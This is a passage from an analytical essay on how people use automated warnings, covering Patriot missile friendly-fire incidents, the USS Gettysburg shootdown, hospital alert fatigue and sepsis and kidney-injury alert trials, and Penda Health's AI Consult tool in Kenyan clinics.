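*Mode confusion* is acting as if a system were in one mode when it is in another. The director's order would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode, with a target already on the system, it amounted to an order to fire. The standby rule made this mistake easier because nothing fired in either mode while the launchers were on standby. It also made the launcher switch the effective trigger, although "ready" still sounded like a preparation.

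Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. He does not say whether the screens at headquarters showed the mode. If they did not, the display was at fault. Otherwise, the director may have overlooked the mode or not thought through what it meant.

The false track and the confusion about the mode were separate errors. If the missile had been real, the same order would have launched an interceptor a little earlier than the director intended, and probably nobody would have objected. A command such as "release launchers to fire" would have made the consequence clear. It might not have saved White, since the director believed the track and might soon have ordered the launch anyway, but it would have preserved the second look that the standby rule was supposed to provide.

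### The Defense Science Board's findings

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight of these engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. It also identified three shortfalls relevant to the friendly-fire incidents.

- Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly. Many training exercises had already shown this, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.
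- The different air defence systems did not share a common picture. The links between them and the means of matching one radar's tracks to another's were missing, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software suited the war badly. The protocol was largely automatic and the operators had learned to trust the software, which would have made sense under heavy missile attack.

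Iraq never mounted such an attack. In 30 days the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The board rounded this to 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. If the computers had mistaken one flight in 4,500 for a missile, they would have reported as many false missiles as real ones. About 60 batteries could observe the same aircraft, so there were millions of chances for a mistake.

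American units fired on 11 targets, two of which were friendly. A crew that always trusted the computer would have been right in nine of those 11 cases. We can't tell from these figures how often the computer was wrong overall, because crews may have dismissed other false tracks without firing.

The board wanted changes to software, displays and training to give operators more involvement and control. Its full report is classified, and the public summary does not identify which display features were at fault.

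### Hawley's explanation and the question of blame

After the war Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how crews could stay vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who led the resulting study, concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to supervise it, and had not accepted that supervising a machine is a different job from operating one. The design made this worse because, in automatic mode, Patriot had few of what he calls "decision leverage points", places where an operator could influence an engagement without switching the automation off.

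Tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the information never reached operator training, according to Hawley's 2007 report. *Machine Failing* cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre as saying that testers had found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Designers assumed that operators would catch such errors, but no test checked whether they could. The crews' training made them unlikely to do so. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in keeping track of everything else in the air had "atrophied".

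An Army board of inquiry also criticized the training, which it said consisted of "rote drills". But it recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director in the F/A-18 case because he had not stopped the engagement. Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, and the board found that enough evidence was available after the launch to justify doing so. Hawley called this an obvious example of hindsight bias. He thinks the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do, and he doubts that the men who launched the missile knew for certain they had hit an F/A-18.

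Central Command's investigation was less favourable to the soldiers. It found that they had violated standard launch procedures, though the published summary did not say how (NBC News, *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*). White's father, a former combat pilot, told Ricks that he did not hold the soldiers responsible (*Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, 2004).

Whether the reprimand was fair depends on whether the director could have seen that the track was false. If his own screen showed this and he had time to read it, the Army board has a reasonable case. If another unit held the evidence, or it became clear only when investigators compared the records, Hawley has the better case. The Army's reports are classified, so the public record doesn't settle the question.

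Hawley has a personal stake in this account, because he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. He recounts that one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. The published version dates from 2005 and mentions the Iraq war, so it cannot prove what the original said. But the Defense Science Board reached much the same conclusions about trust and automation, which makes his account more credible.

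*Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Army bought the system. The contractor, Raytheon, settled the design early, and soldiers tried it only when changes had become expensive. The study quotes Hawley on an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect could have changed its settings, which the Army fielded because it had already paid for it. Nothing links that panel to the events of 2003. The study also argues that more experienced crews would probably not have done much better, since they would have had very little time to overrule the computer and very little information to base that decision on. That argument is persuasive for the ghost track but less so for the Tornado, because the British inquiry thought that simply waiting would probably have been enough.

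Requiring a person to approve firing does not solve the problem by itself. Kahn and colleagues note that in some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator approved engaging a misidentified track. After the war, the Army added oversight of firing decisions and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. But when Hawley's team tested new software in 2006, it again saw simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and in 2017 Hawley wrote that such incidents still occurred in tests.

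### USS Gettysburg, 2024

In that test, the Army tried reforms including a larger control centre for each battalion, similar in concept to a Navy cruiser's combat information centre. More people and more screens have not prevented such accidents at sea. Shortly before 2 a.m. on 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both crew members ejected and survived. About a minute later, the cruiser fired at a second F/A-18, and the missile passed one or two plane lengths behind it.

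Yemen's Houthi movement had attacked the ships that night with drones and cruise missiles, and the Gettysburg's crew mistook the returning jets for another attack. The Navy finished its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the mistake to too little training with the other ships, a lack of cohesion among them, and a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up when a colleague is about to make a mistake. This official summary does not mention equipment.

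Press accounts of the full investigation give more detail. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's IFF had failed repeatedly during the deployment, sometimes by showing out-of-date information, and that the data link for sharing positions with other units was unreliable. The sailors on watch did not know the IFF was not working. The Washington Times (2025) adds that they had just taken over from another shift and that the jets appeared on their screens as "unknown" contacts.

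"Unknown" was accurate, because the ship had not identified the aircraft. When the IFF is working, the label suggests that an aircraft is not friendly, since a friendly one would have answered. It means much less when the IFF is broken, so the operators needed to know about the fault. A prominent warning might have told them even if the previous shift forgot to mention it. It is less clear whether a warning would have prevented the shootdown, since investigators found "multiple data points" that should already have identified the jets as friendly.

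The Navy held the commanding officer responsible. Its investigators called his decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" (Breaking Defense, 2025) and judged it against the "totality of information" available to the crew. They also criticised over-reliance on the accuracy of the ship's technology, but acknowledged that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. As in the F/A-18 case of 2003, the fact that information was available does not show that anyone could have put it together in time. The Navy also found the IFF software problem on other ships and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, so it evidently thought the equipment mattered too.

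### Trust in right and wrong output

Rogers, on the Vincennes, would have done better to rely more on his computer's data, while the Patriot crews would have done better to rely less on theirs. A bolder missile symbol might have helped the crews against the nine real missiles, but it would also have made the two mistakes even harder to stop.

Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that a mass missile attack requires a high level of automation, because operators who checked every track could be overwhelmed. A display that marked every classification as uncertain would slow crews down against real missiles, and they would probably learn to ignore the mark.

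Showing the evidence along with the verdict is a more promising approach. For the Tornado, the screen could have shown that the track was descending towards a friendly airfield, that there was no reply to Mode 4 and that the battery could not check Mode 1. Those facts would have looked different for a real anti-radiation missile aimed at the battery, so they could have made the crew doubt the verdict when it was wrong. Showing evidence without a verdict worked at first in Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, but those readers did not have to decide within a minute whether a missile was about to kill them. For the ghost track, evidence from the same radars might have looked just as convincing as the verdict.

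After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. That rule would probably have saved both aircraft. Hawley thought it also made Patriot ineffective, because a ballistic missile often arrives before a crew can get permission to fire. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop, so it is unknown whether the rule would have let one through.

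## Hospital alerts that are correct and do not help

In 2013 a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) ordered 38½ antibiotic pills for a 16-year-old boy who needed one. The hospital's software flagged the overdose to her and then to the pharmacist. Both dismissed the alerts, and a nurse gave the boy the pills. Robert Wachter, a senior physician at UCSF, tells the story in his book *The Digital Doctor*.

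### How one pill became 38½

The boy, who had a rare genetic disease and had come in for a colonoscopy, was due a single dose of the antibiotic Septra that evening. Salber (2015), in *Hope, hype and harm at the dawn of medicine's computer age*, a review of Wachter's book, traces the dosing error to the order form. The pharmacist had asked the doctor to correct her first order to 160 mg, or one pill. She typed 160, but the form had kept the first order's unit, milligrams per kilogram of body weight. The software multiplied 160 by the boy's weight, which must have been about 38.5 kg, and produced a dose of more than six grams. EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, attributes the error to a default setting for children under 40 kg. Both explanations may be right, since that default could have set the unit of the first order.

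A pop-up then warned the doctor about the dose. She had a long list of unfinished tasks, took the message for "yet another annoying one" and clicked it away, according to a passage from Wachter quoted in EyeWorld. Colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), an introduction to the subject on a US government patient-safety site. The pharmacist also clicked past a warning. A robot then dispensed the pills, so no pharmacist had the chance to handle them and question how many there were.

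The nurse wondered about the dose. She was covering a ward she didn't know and had only ever given this drug as a liquid or a drip. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, who was busy, but scanned the barcode on the first pill instead. The scan confirmed that the intended dose was 39 pills (the software's 38½, rounded up), and she guessed that the boy might be in a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before the procedure, so he took them all. He later felt "numb all over", according to The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016), then had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

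The barcode scan and the overdose warning were both correct. The scan showed that the pills matched the order, but the nurse needed to know whether the order was safe. She could have learned that from the warning, but as far as these accounts show, it appeared only to the doctor and the pharmacist.

The accounts say only that the warning was a pop-up that the doctor took for a routine one, so it is hard to judge how much its wording or layout contributed. Still, a screen that made her confirm "38½ pills" would probably have stopped her, so this was likely an interface-induced failure. *Using a computerized provider order entry system to meet the unique prescribing needs of children* describes a similar safeguard from 2011. A doctor who enters an extreme dose has to type the same value again, because clicking "OK" takes too little thought. This guards against typing errors, but it might not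 have caught this mistake, because the doctor meant to type 160 and would have typed it again.

### Why most alerts are false

UCSF's doctors received about 30,000 pop-up alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000, according to Wachter in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?*. PSNet's editors attribute alert fatigue to the number of alerts and to how few of them matter, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them. Most alerts for a rare condition are false, as with the suicide alerts at Vanderbilt.

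Suppose a hospital uses an alert system to screen 1,000 patients for a condition that 2% of them have. The system's *sensitivity*, the share of affected patients it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of unaffected patients it does not flag, is 90%.

- 20 patients have the condition. The system flags 0.8 × 20 = 16 of them and misses 4.
- 980 patients do not have it. The system flags 0.1 × 980 = 98 of them anyway.
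- The positive predictive value is 16 / (16 + 98), or 14%.

A doctor who dismissed every alert would be right about six times in seven. The hospital could raise the threshold so the system flags only patients with higher scores. The lower two rows of this table show plausible results.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | True alerts | False alerts (rounded) | Missed patients | Positive predictive value |
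|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 90% | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| Medium | 60% | 97% | 12 | 29 | 8 | 29% |
| High | 40% | 99% | 8 | 10 | 12 | 45% |

Raising the threshold from low to medium removes 69 false alerts but misses four more sick patients. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how clinicians respond. If they act on half of the true alerts at the low threshold, they help eight patients. To help as many, they would have to act on two-thirds of the true alerts at the medium threshold and all of them at the high threshold. People probably pay more attention when alerts are rarer and more often right, but the hospital would have to measure how much. Only a more accurate model can cut the false alerts without missing more patients.

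### How often clinicians override alerts

Clinicians override the vast majority of warnings in prescribing systems, even "critical" ones about severe harm, according to a PSNet article last reviewed in 2024. Most of the exact figures quoted are older. Doctors overrode 83% of allergy alerts in 2004 and nearly 88% in 2013, according to a study described on PsychiatryOnline. In KFF Health News' *Screen Flashes And Pop-Up Reminders*, the researcher Shobha Phansalkar says clinicians ignore between 49% and 96% of safety notifications. Such a wide range suggests that the rate depends heavily on the type of alert and the hospital.

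Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Pharmaceutical Press cites a study of an emergency department where clinicians overrode more than 90% of alerts, which was about right because only 28 of the 382 alerts were clinically appropriate. It also cites a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that set off alerts, in which the alerts probably prevented 402 adverse drug effects, or about one for every 700 prescriptions.

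In one hospital study that PSNet summarises, clinicians overrode nearly 340,000 alerts in three years. Almost all the overrides of allergy and duplicate-drug alerts were appropriate, but most overrides of warnings about a patient's age or kidney function were not.

Overrides can also lead to harm. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2020 review, cites a study that linked overridden drug interaction warnings to 22 serious adverse events in three months. In another study, summarised by PSNet, researchers checked antibiotic prescriptions with overridden alerts and found that many overdoses had reached patients and caused symptoms. Neither study shows how many of these overrides came from fatigue, since a doctor can read a warning carefully and still reject it for a bad reason. PSNet acknowledges that few studies have measured the harm from alert fatigue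 itself, but it cites a 2011 Boston Globe investigation that attributed more than 200 deaths over five years to bedside alarms that staff had not properly heeded.

### The Yale kidney-injury trial

*Acute kidney injury* is a sudden decline in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. It occurs in about 15% of hospital patients, usually without symptoms, and fewer than half of the cases appear in the medical record. Many hospitals therefore introduced an automatic alert. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested one on 6,030 adults in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven Health System.

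The software applied the standard definition, which uses creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. Patients qualified if their creatinine rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or reached 1.5 times its lowest level of the past week. When a clinician opened a qualifying patient's record, the software randomly assigned the patient to alerts or to usual care. In the alert group, every clinician who could write orders for the patient saw a pop-up each time they opened the record, until they agreed or disagreed with the diagnosis. The pop-up offered to add the diagnosis to the patient's problem list and linked to a menu of tests. In the usual-care group, the software recorded the alerts without showing them.

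Nearly all of these alerts were true, unlike those in the worked example. Laboratory errors brought 11 patients who had never had a kidney injury into the trial, and the other 99.8% met the definition.

Within 14 days, 21.3% of the patients with alerts and 20.9% of those without had died, gone on dialysis or developed a more severe injury. Chance could easily explain that difference. Clinicians had noticed the alerts, since they documented the diagnosis for 70% of patients with alerts and 63% of those without, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8%. They consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups.

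The information got past all six points, listed in the first section, where it can be lost between a system and a person. Doctors saw the alert, and at least some believed it and acted on it. But the alert gave a diagnosis without guidance on what to do about it. Acute kidney injury has many causes, and Wilson and colleagues note that no strategy has been proven to reduce the damage. A clearer pop-up with the same content would probably have made little difference.

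#### The deaths in the non-teaching hospitals

At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the 379 patients with alerts (15.6%) died within 14 days, compared with 33 of the 386 without alerts (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, death rates calculated from the published counts were 7.9% with alerts and 9.0% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Across all six hospitals, the death rate was 8.9% in both groups.

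There are good reasons to take the excess deaths seriously. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance in two hospitals of this size. Adjusting for how ill the patients were reduced the relative risk from 1.82 to 1.58 but did not remove it. The 8.6% death rate among patients without alerts was not unusually low, since it matched the rate in the same hospitals two years before the trial. The researchers had also already planned to compare the hospitals when the alerts started in the two where they later found harm.

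But the researchers had not planned to divide the hospitals into teaching and non-teaching. They found that this division explained the variation only after they had the results, and choosing a grouping that way tends to exaggerate the difference. Anyone who believes that the alerts killed patients in the non-teaching hospitals also has to explain why they didn't in the teaching hospitals. An earlier trial by the same group provides little support for the belief that alerts kill patients, since the death rate was 7.7% with alerts and 7.1% without.

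The researchers looked for a mechanism and did not find one. They suspected that extra fluids were overloading patients, but accounting for fluids did not change the difference in deaths. Neither did accounting for medicines, specialist consultations or the type of clinician who saw the alert. They also considered alert fatigue, but the number of other alerts did not explain the deaths. This is a crude test, because two clinicians who receive the same number of alerts may not be equally tired of them. NephJC (2021), an online journal club for kidney specialists, considered the same explanations and found no answer either. One guess is that the alerts distracted staff from more urgent work or pushed doctors to do something unnecessary for fear of a lawsuit. Another is that larger hospitals had safeguards that the smaller ones lacked.

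Wilson and colleagues call the subgroup result "hypothesis generating", which seems right. But they also write that the assumption of minimal risk, on which they had enrolled patients without asking for consent, "proved incorrect", and that goes further than their evidence. The trial does show that a hospital can't assume an alert is harmless just because it is correct.

#### Adding advice to the alert

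An alert that recommends a specific action might work better. NephJC reported in 2021 that the same researchers were ready to begin a second trial, ELAIA-2, in which specific recommendations would follow the alert. An obvious recommendation would be to stop medicines that can damage the kidneys. In the first trial, among patients already taking anti-inflammatory painkillers, 35.8% of those with alerts and 41.3% of those without received them again within a day. That difference could be due to chance, and the alert had not mentioned their medicines.

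Earlier programmes that combined alerts with other help had mixed results. Wilson and colleagues cite a British randomised trial covering 24,059 episodes of kidney injury, in which patients went home sooner but were no less likely to die. They also cite a study of 64,512 patients in which the death rate fell from 10.2% to 9.4% after a hospital group introduced decision support. That study had no comparison group from the same period, so other improvements in care could explain the fall.

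### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, suits alerts better than kidney injury does because doctors can treat it and early treatment matters. Poor accuracy limited some older systems. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent test in which a widely used model from the software company Epic had a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The fault there was in the model itself, so the result is weak evidence about the systems that hospitals have tried since.

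The largest recent trial, SCREEN, appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2025. Its alerts used a simple rule instead of machine learning. They went to the nurse and the doctor when a patient had two of three warning signs within 12 hours: fast breathing, low blood pressure and an altered mental state. According to Critical Care Reviews, 43 wards in five Saudi hospitals switched the alerts on at different times, in random order. Until a ward switched them on, the same software ran there silently.

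Among 60,055 admissions, 3.2% of patients with alerts and 3.1% of patients without died in hospital within 90 days. After the researchers adjusted for the time period and for differences between wards, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts. The adjustment was justified because patients with alerts came mostly from the later months, during the pandemic, and 11.8% of them had COVID-19 on admission, against 5.2% of the others. But the benefit appears only after the adjustment, so the evidence for it depends on the statistical model being right.

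Unlike the Yale alert, the Saudi one came with a procedure. Staff had to acknowledge it and assess the patient at the bedside, and the software recommended tests and treatments. Nurses and doctors each acknowledged the alerts for almost three-quarters of the patients who triggered them. Among patients who triggered an alert, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% on wards where the alerts were silent. After adjustment, patients with alerts needed fewer drugs to support their blood pressure, but they had more cardiac-arrest calls, started dialysis more often and had more infections with *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut bacterium that often takes hold after antibiotics.

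Smaller randomised trials of machine-learning alerts have had mixed results. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a trial by Shimabukuro and colleagues in which the alert group had shorter stays and fewer deaths, and one by Scott and colleagues in which alerts had no material effect. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, from 2025, describes a Thai trial in which 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arriving, compared with about 60% of the other patients.

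Studies without randomisation often report larger benefits, but they are harder to interpret. One well-known analysis found 18.7% fewer deaths among patients when clinicians confirmed the sepsis alert within three hours. As *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out, the analysis compared patients whose doctors responded quickly with patients whose doctors did not. Doctors may respond faster on well-staffed shifts or when a patient is obviously infected, and both could affect survival regardless of the alert.

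A 2026 Korean study has a different weakness because it does not clearly show that AI alerts saved lives by speeding up treatment. *Implementation of an AI-Based Clinical Decision Support System Predicting In-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* reports that 6.66% of sepsis patients died with the alerts and 9.82% without. But among all patients with alerts, doctors stepped up antibiotics only 2.6 hours earlier on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

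A correct, early alert may also give doctors no new information. *Do Customized Electronic Health Records-Based Sepsis Alerts Help Clinicians Treat Suspected Sepsis* covers 7,084 emergency patients with suspected sepsis. The alert came before the first antibiotic order for 78% of them, but it did not lead doctors to order antibiotics sooner. The doctors may already have suspected sepsis and been waiting for test results. In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into Sepsis Predictive Tool Improves Clinical Acceptance* (2026), emergency staff accepted more alerts after researchers added a language model to the system, and antibiotics were not delayed. That is encouraging, but accepting an alert helps a patient only if it changes the treatment.

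### Whether fewer alerts are safer

Wachter argues that unnecessary alerts are dangerous because they make people less likely to notice the necessary ones. If that is right, removing unnecessary alerts should make patients safer. Very few studies have removed alerts and then measured the harm to patients.

*Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment* (Pu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested reduced use of the alarms that sound when a frail patient gets out of a bed or chair. An earlier study had found that 52% of these alarms were false and that nurses who were not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive, by which time the patient may have fallen. The researchers randomly assigned 18 wards in Melbourne to use fewer alarms or none. They had agreed in advance to accept up to two extra falls per 1,000 patient-days.

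With fewer alarms, the best estimate was 0.22 extra falls, with an upper limit just under two. With no alarms, the estimate was 0.90 and the upper limit 3.68, so the trial could not rule out a meaningful increase. Patients on the wards without alarms said alarms disturbed their sleep less. But many wards did not keep to their assigned level, and those assigned no alarms complied in only 29 of 45 ward-months. The trial supports cutting back on these alarms, but it provides no evidence that doing so prevents falls.

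The evidence on drug alerts covers what doctors prescribe, not patient outcomes. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* describes a machine-learning filter at Sheba Medical Center in Israel that produced about 100 times fewer alerts than the old rules and "over 8 times as many prescribing changes". That could mean eight times as many changes in total, which would be a remarkable success. It could also mean eight times as many per alert, in which case the total fell by about 92% and whether patients were safer depends on whether the lost changes mattered. In a test of the same filter at two Boston hospitals, the existing system would have missed 68% of the problems the filter flagged, so part of the filter's value may come from finding different errors, not only from producing fewer alerts.

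Hospitals can also send different alerts to different people. PSNet's *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (2019) summarises a review that found this reduced alert fatigue more than other designs did, but the review compared override rates, not injuries.

Wachter proposes removing any alert that people dismiss every time. This would work well for the allergy and duplicate-drug warnings in the study of 340,000 overrides. But doctors also dismissed many warnings about age and kidney function that they should have followed, and a hospital that removed alerts based only on override rates could lose those too. It would do better to check a sample of the overridden prescriptions first, as the antibiotic researchers did before they removed some useless alerts. According to PSNet's editors, software companies have also been reluctant to remove alerts because they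 fear liability if a patient is harmed and there was no warning.

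## AI Consult in Kenyan clinics: where on the screen a warning appears

A hospital that cannot make its alerts more accurate can still choose which ones interrupt people. Penda Health, a private network of 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, built its warning tool, AI Consult, on that principle. The tool sends the patient's record to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o several times during a visit. If the model finds no problem, a green tick appears. A moderate concern produces a yellow bell, which the clinician can open or ignore. A serious concern opens a red pop-up, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

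Clinical officers see most of Penda's patients. They train for three years and intern for one, then diagnose and prescribe independently. They treat people of every age with every kind of complaint, so they have good reason to want a second opinion.

### The button that clinicians had to press

The first version, from February 2024, gave advice only when the clinician clicked a button in the patient's record and chose a type of advice. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026) found in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. Clinicians mainly pressed the button for difficult or unclear cases and might skip it when a case looked familiar. People normally use a consultant this way, but a clinician who is confidently wrong sees no reason to ask. Obong’o and colleagues therefore urge designers to look for alternatives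 to advice on request.

Even when clinicians asked for advice, it often didn't change what they did. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of doctors working in Kenya reviewed 1,469 visits from mid-2024. They judged that 99% of the responses fitted local guidelines, but in 62% of visits clinicians had made no changes in response to the advice. In 362 visits, the clinician's first notes contained a risk to the patient and the tool gave helpful guidance, but the clinician made no changes. Harmful advice appeared in 115 visits. By the paper's count, clinicians acted on 58% of it, compared with 22% of the beneficial advice.

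Users who follow bad advice more readily than good advice would be better off without any, but comparing how often clinicians followed each may be unfair. Agweyu and colleagues audited the outputs that the panel had marked as major safety concerns and found that most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can follow such advice by leaving the plan unchanged, but has to revise it to follow helpful advice. The panel also reviewed only the longest type of reply, which ran to several paragraphs. Most clinicians preferred a short summary, and they may have used it differently.

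### How the traffic light works

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in January 2025. This version runs a check whenever the clinician finishes typing and leaves one of five parts of the record (the main complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines). The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action.

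In one visit, a clinician diagnosed tonsillitis in a two-year-old who had been vomiting. A blood test showed anaemia, which the clinician left out of the diagnosis. A red alert flagged the omission, and the clinician added iron deficiency anaemia to the record.

| Colour | What appears | How the clinician reads the advice | Example from the treatment instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | A tick | By clicking, if they wish | A complete plan that follows the guidelines |
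| Yellow | A bell | By clicking, if they wish | A cough syrup of doubtful value |
| Red | A pop-up | It opens by itself | Antibiotics for a confirmed viral illness |

AI Consult's model picks the colour of an alert from written definitions and examples, so Penda moves the threshold by rewriting them. With the Vanderbilt suicide model, the hospital chose a cut-off for the number the model produced. In early tests, AI Consult raised too many red alerts about gaps in the patient's history. The alerts were reasonable, but satisfying all of them would have required too drastic a change in how Penda's clinicians worked, so Penda relaxed the definition of red to reduce them.

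The published instructions for vital signs also contradict themselves. They class a breathing complaint with no recorded breathing rate as yellow in one place and red in another, so the same omission could produce a bell for one patient and a pop-up for the next.

Penda needed several attempts to get the timing of the checks right. It first considered running them only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early design, acknowledging a red alert triggered a new check. The model then evaluated notes the clinician was still writing and sometimes raised another red alert, and acknowledging that one triggered yet another check.

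Penda originally planned only the red pop-ups. It added the yellow bell because many worthwhile corrections were not urgent enough for an interruption, and the green tick because clinicians who saw nothing on the screen were waiting in case a warning was coming. After the launch, staff who watched clinicians at work found that replies arrived too slowly to be useful, and engineers cut the average response time to under three seconds.

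### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues tested this version in 15 clinics between January and April 2025. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. Penda randomly gave the tool to half the clinicians in each clinic. For the others, the model ran silently and logged the alerts it would have shown. After some clinicians left, 57 with the tool and 49 without it handled nearly 40,000 visits.

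A panel of 108 doctors then rated the notes from a random sample of visits without knowing who had used the tool. From the second month on, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors occurred in about 35% of visits without the tool and 29% with it, and treatment errors in about 57% without it and 49% with it.

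The panel of doctors rated each visit from the clinician's notes, and two doctors rating the same visit agreed only moderately better than chance would predict. Clinicians with the tool also wrote longer notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they recorded rather than in the care they gave. This probably matters most for history-taking, where errors fell by 32%, because the panel could not tell an unrecorded question from one that was never asked. It matters less for prescriptions, which appear in the record either way, and the panel found fewer wrong medicines among clinicians with the tool.

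#### Red alerts left unresolved

After a red pop-up, the clinician can change the decision or keep it. If they change it, the model checks again and may return a milder colour. Penda's "left in red" rate is the share of visits in which the last check of any part of the record was still red.

At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so clinicians who could see the alerts were resolving hardly more of the problems than those who could not. Penda's staff reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, which suggested that clinicians were overlooking them, leaving them unread or choosing not to act on them.

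In March Penda began coaching clinicians. Respected colleagues in each clinic showed how they used the tool, and Penda told clinicians their own "left in red" rate and how it compared with their peers'. Coaches also asked them to write their notes during the visit. Some had been writing them afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine that the alert warned about. The "left in red" rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

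The benefit grew over the same period. In the first month, diagnostic errors were 6% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4% lower, and chance could explain both differences. The later reductions, 16% and 13%, were less likely to be due to chance. But Penda had also made the tool faster and more reliable, so it is unclear from the study how much the coaching contributed. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap, so the increase itself could be due to chance.

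Unresolved alerts fell partly because clinicians made fewer mistakes to begin with. The share of visits in which the first check of at least one part of the record came back red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, but did not fall among those without it. Clinicians with the tool had apparently learned what would trigger a red alert.

Ranking clinicians by their unresolved alerts rewards them for clearing alerts whether or not the alerts are right. One clinician complained of getting a red alert for prescribing an injection even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything. A clinician in that position can lower their score by changing a correct prescription. The panel's ratings suggest that the tool's benefits outweighed this harm overall, but they do not measure how often clinicians made such changes.

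### The two deaths

Two patients in the study died, one in each group. Korom and colleagues write in their discussion that correct use of AI Consult might have prevented both deaths, but the paper's detailed account does not establish that either clinician ignored a warning on the screen.

One young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat saw a clinician in the group without the tool. The model still ran in the background and raised several red alerts recommending a closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them.

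The other patient was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels, whose clinician did have the tool. The model raised several red alerts that recommended reassessing the child's breathing and giving oxygen. It is unclear whether the clinician saw them. The infant died early in the first month, when red alerts did not reliably appear and Penda was not yet recording whether clinicians acknowledged them.

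| | Young adult | Infant |
|---|---|---|
| Group | Without the tool | With the tool |
| Red alerts generated | Several | Several |
| Alerts shown to the clinician | No | Unknown |
| Reviewers' conclusion | Might have prevented the lapse in care if visible and followed | Would probably have prevented or reduced the harm if seen or heeded |

The reviewers knew how each case had ended, which makes a warning look more decisive than it would have at the time. Their conclusion about the young adult also concerns the lapse in care, and a closer examination might still have found the problem too late to save the patient.

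The infant's death is the better candidate for a failure caused by the interface. The advice seems to have been right, the clinician was supposed to see it, and the display was unreliable. But if the alert did appear and the clinician rejected it, a more reliable display would not have helped. The young adult's clinician did not get the warning because the study was designed to withhold it. Nobody had yet shown that the alerts improved care, and without the silent log nobody would have known that the model had produced an alert.

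These deaths were among 12 safety reports during the study, and the reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had caused harm. In three reports from the group with the tool, better presentation could not have helped because the model had failed to suggest a safer course. One of the three involved a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

### The 2026 trial

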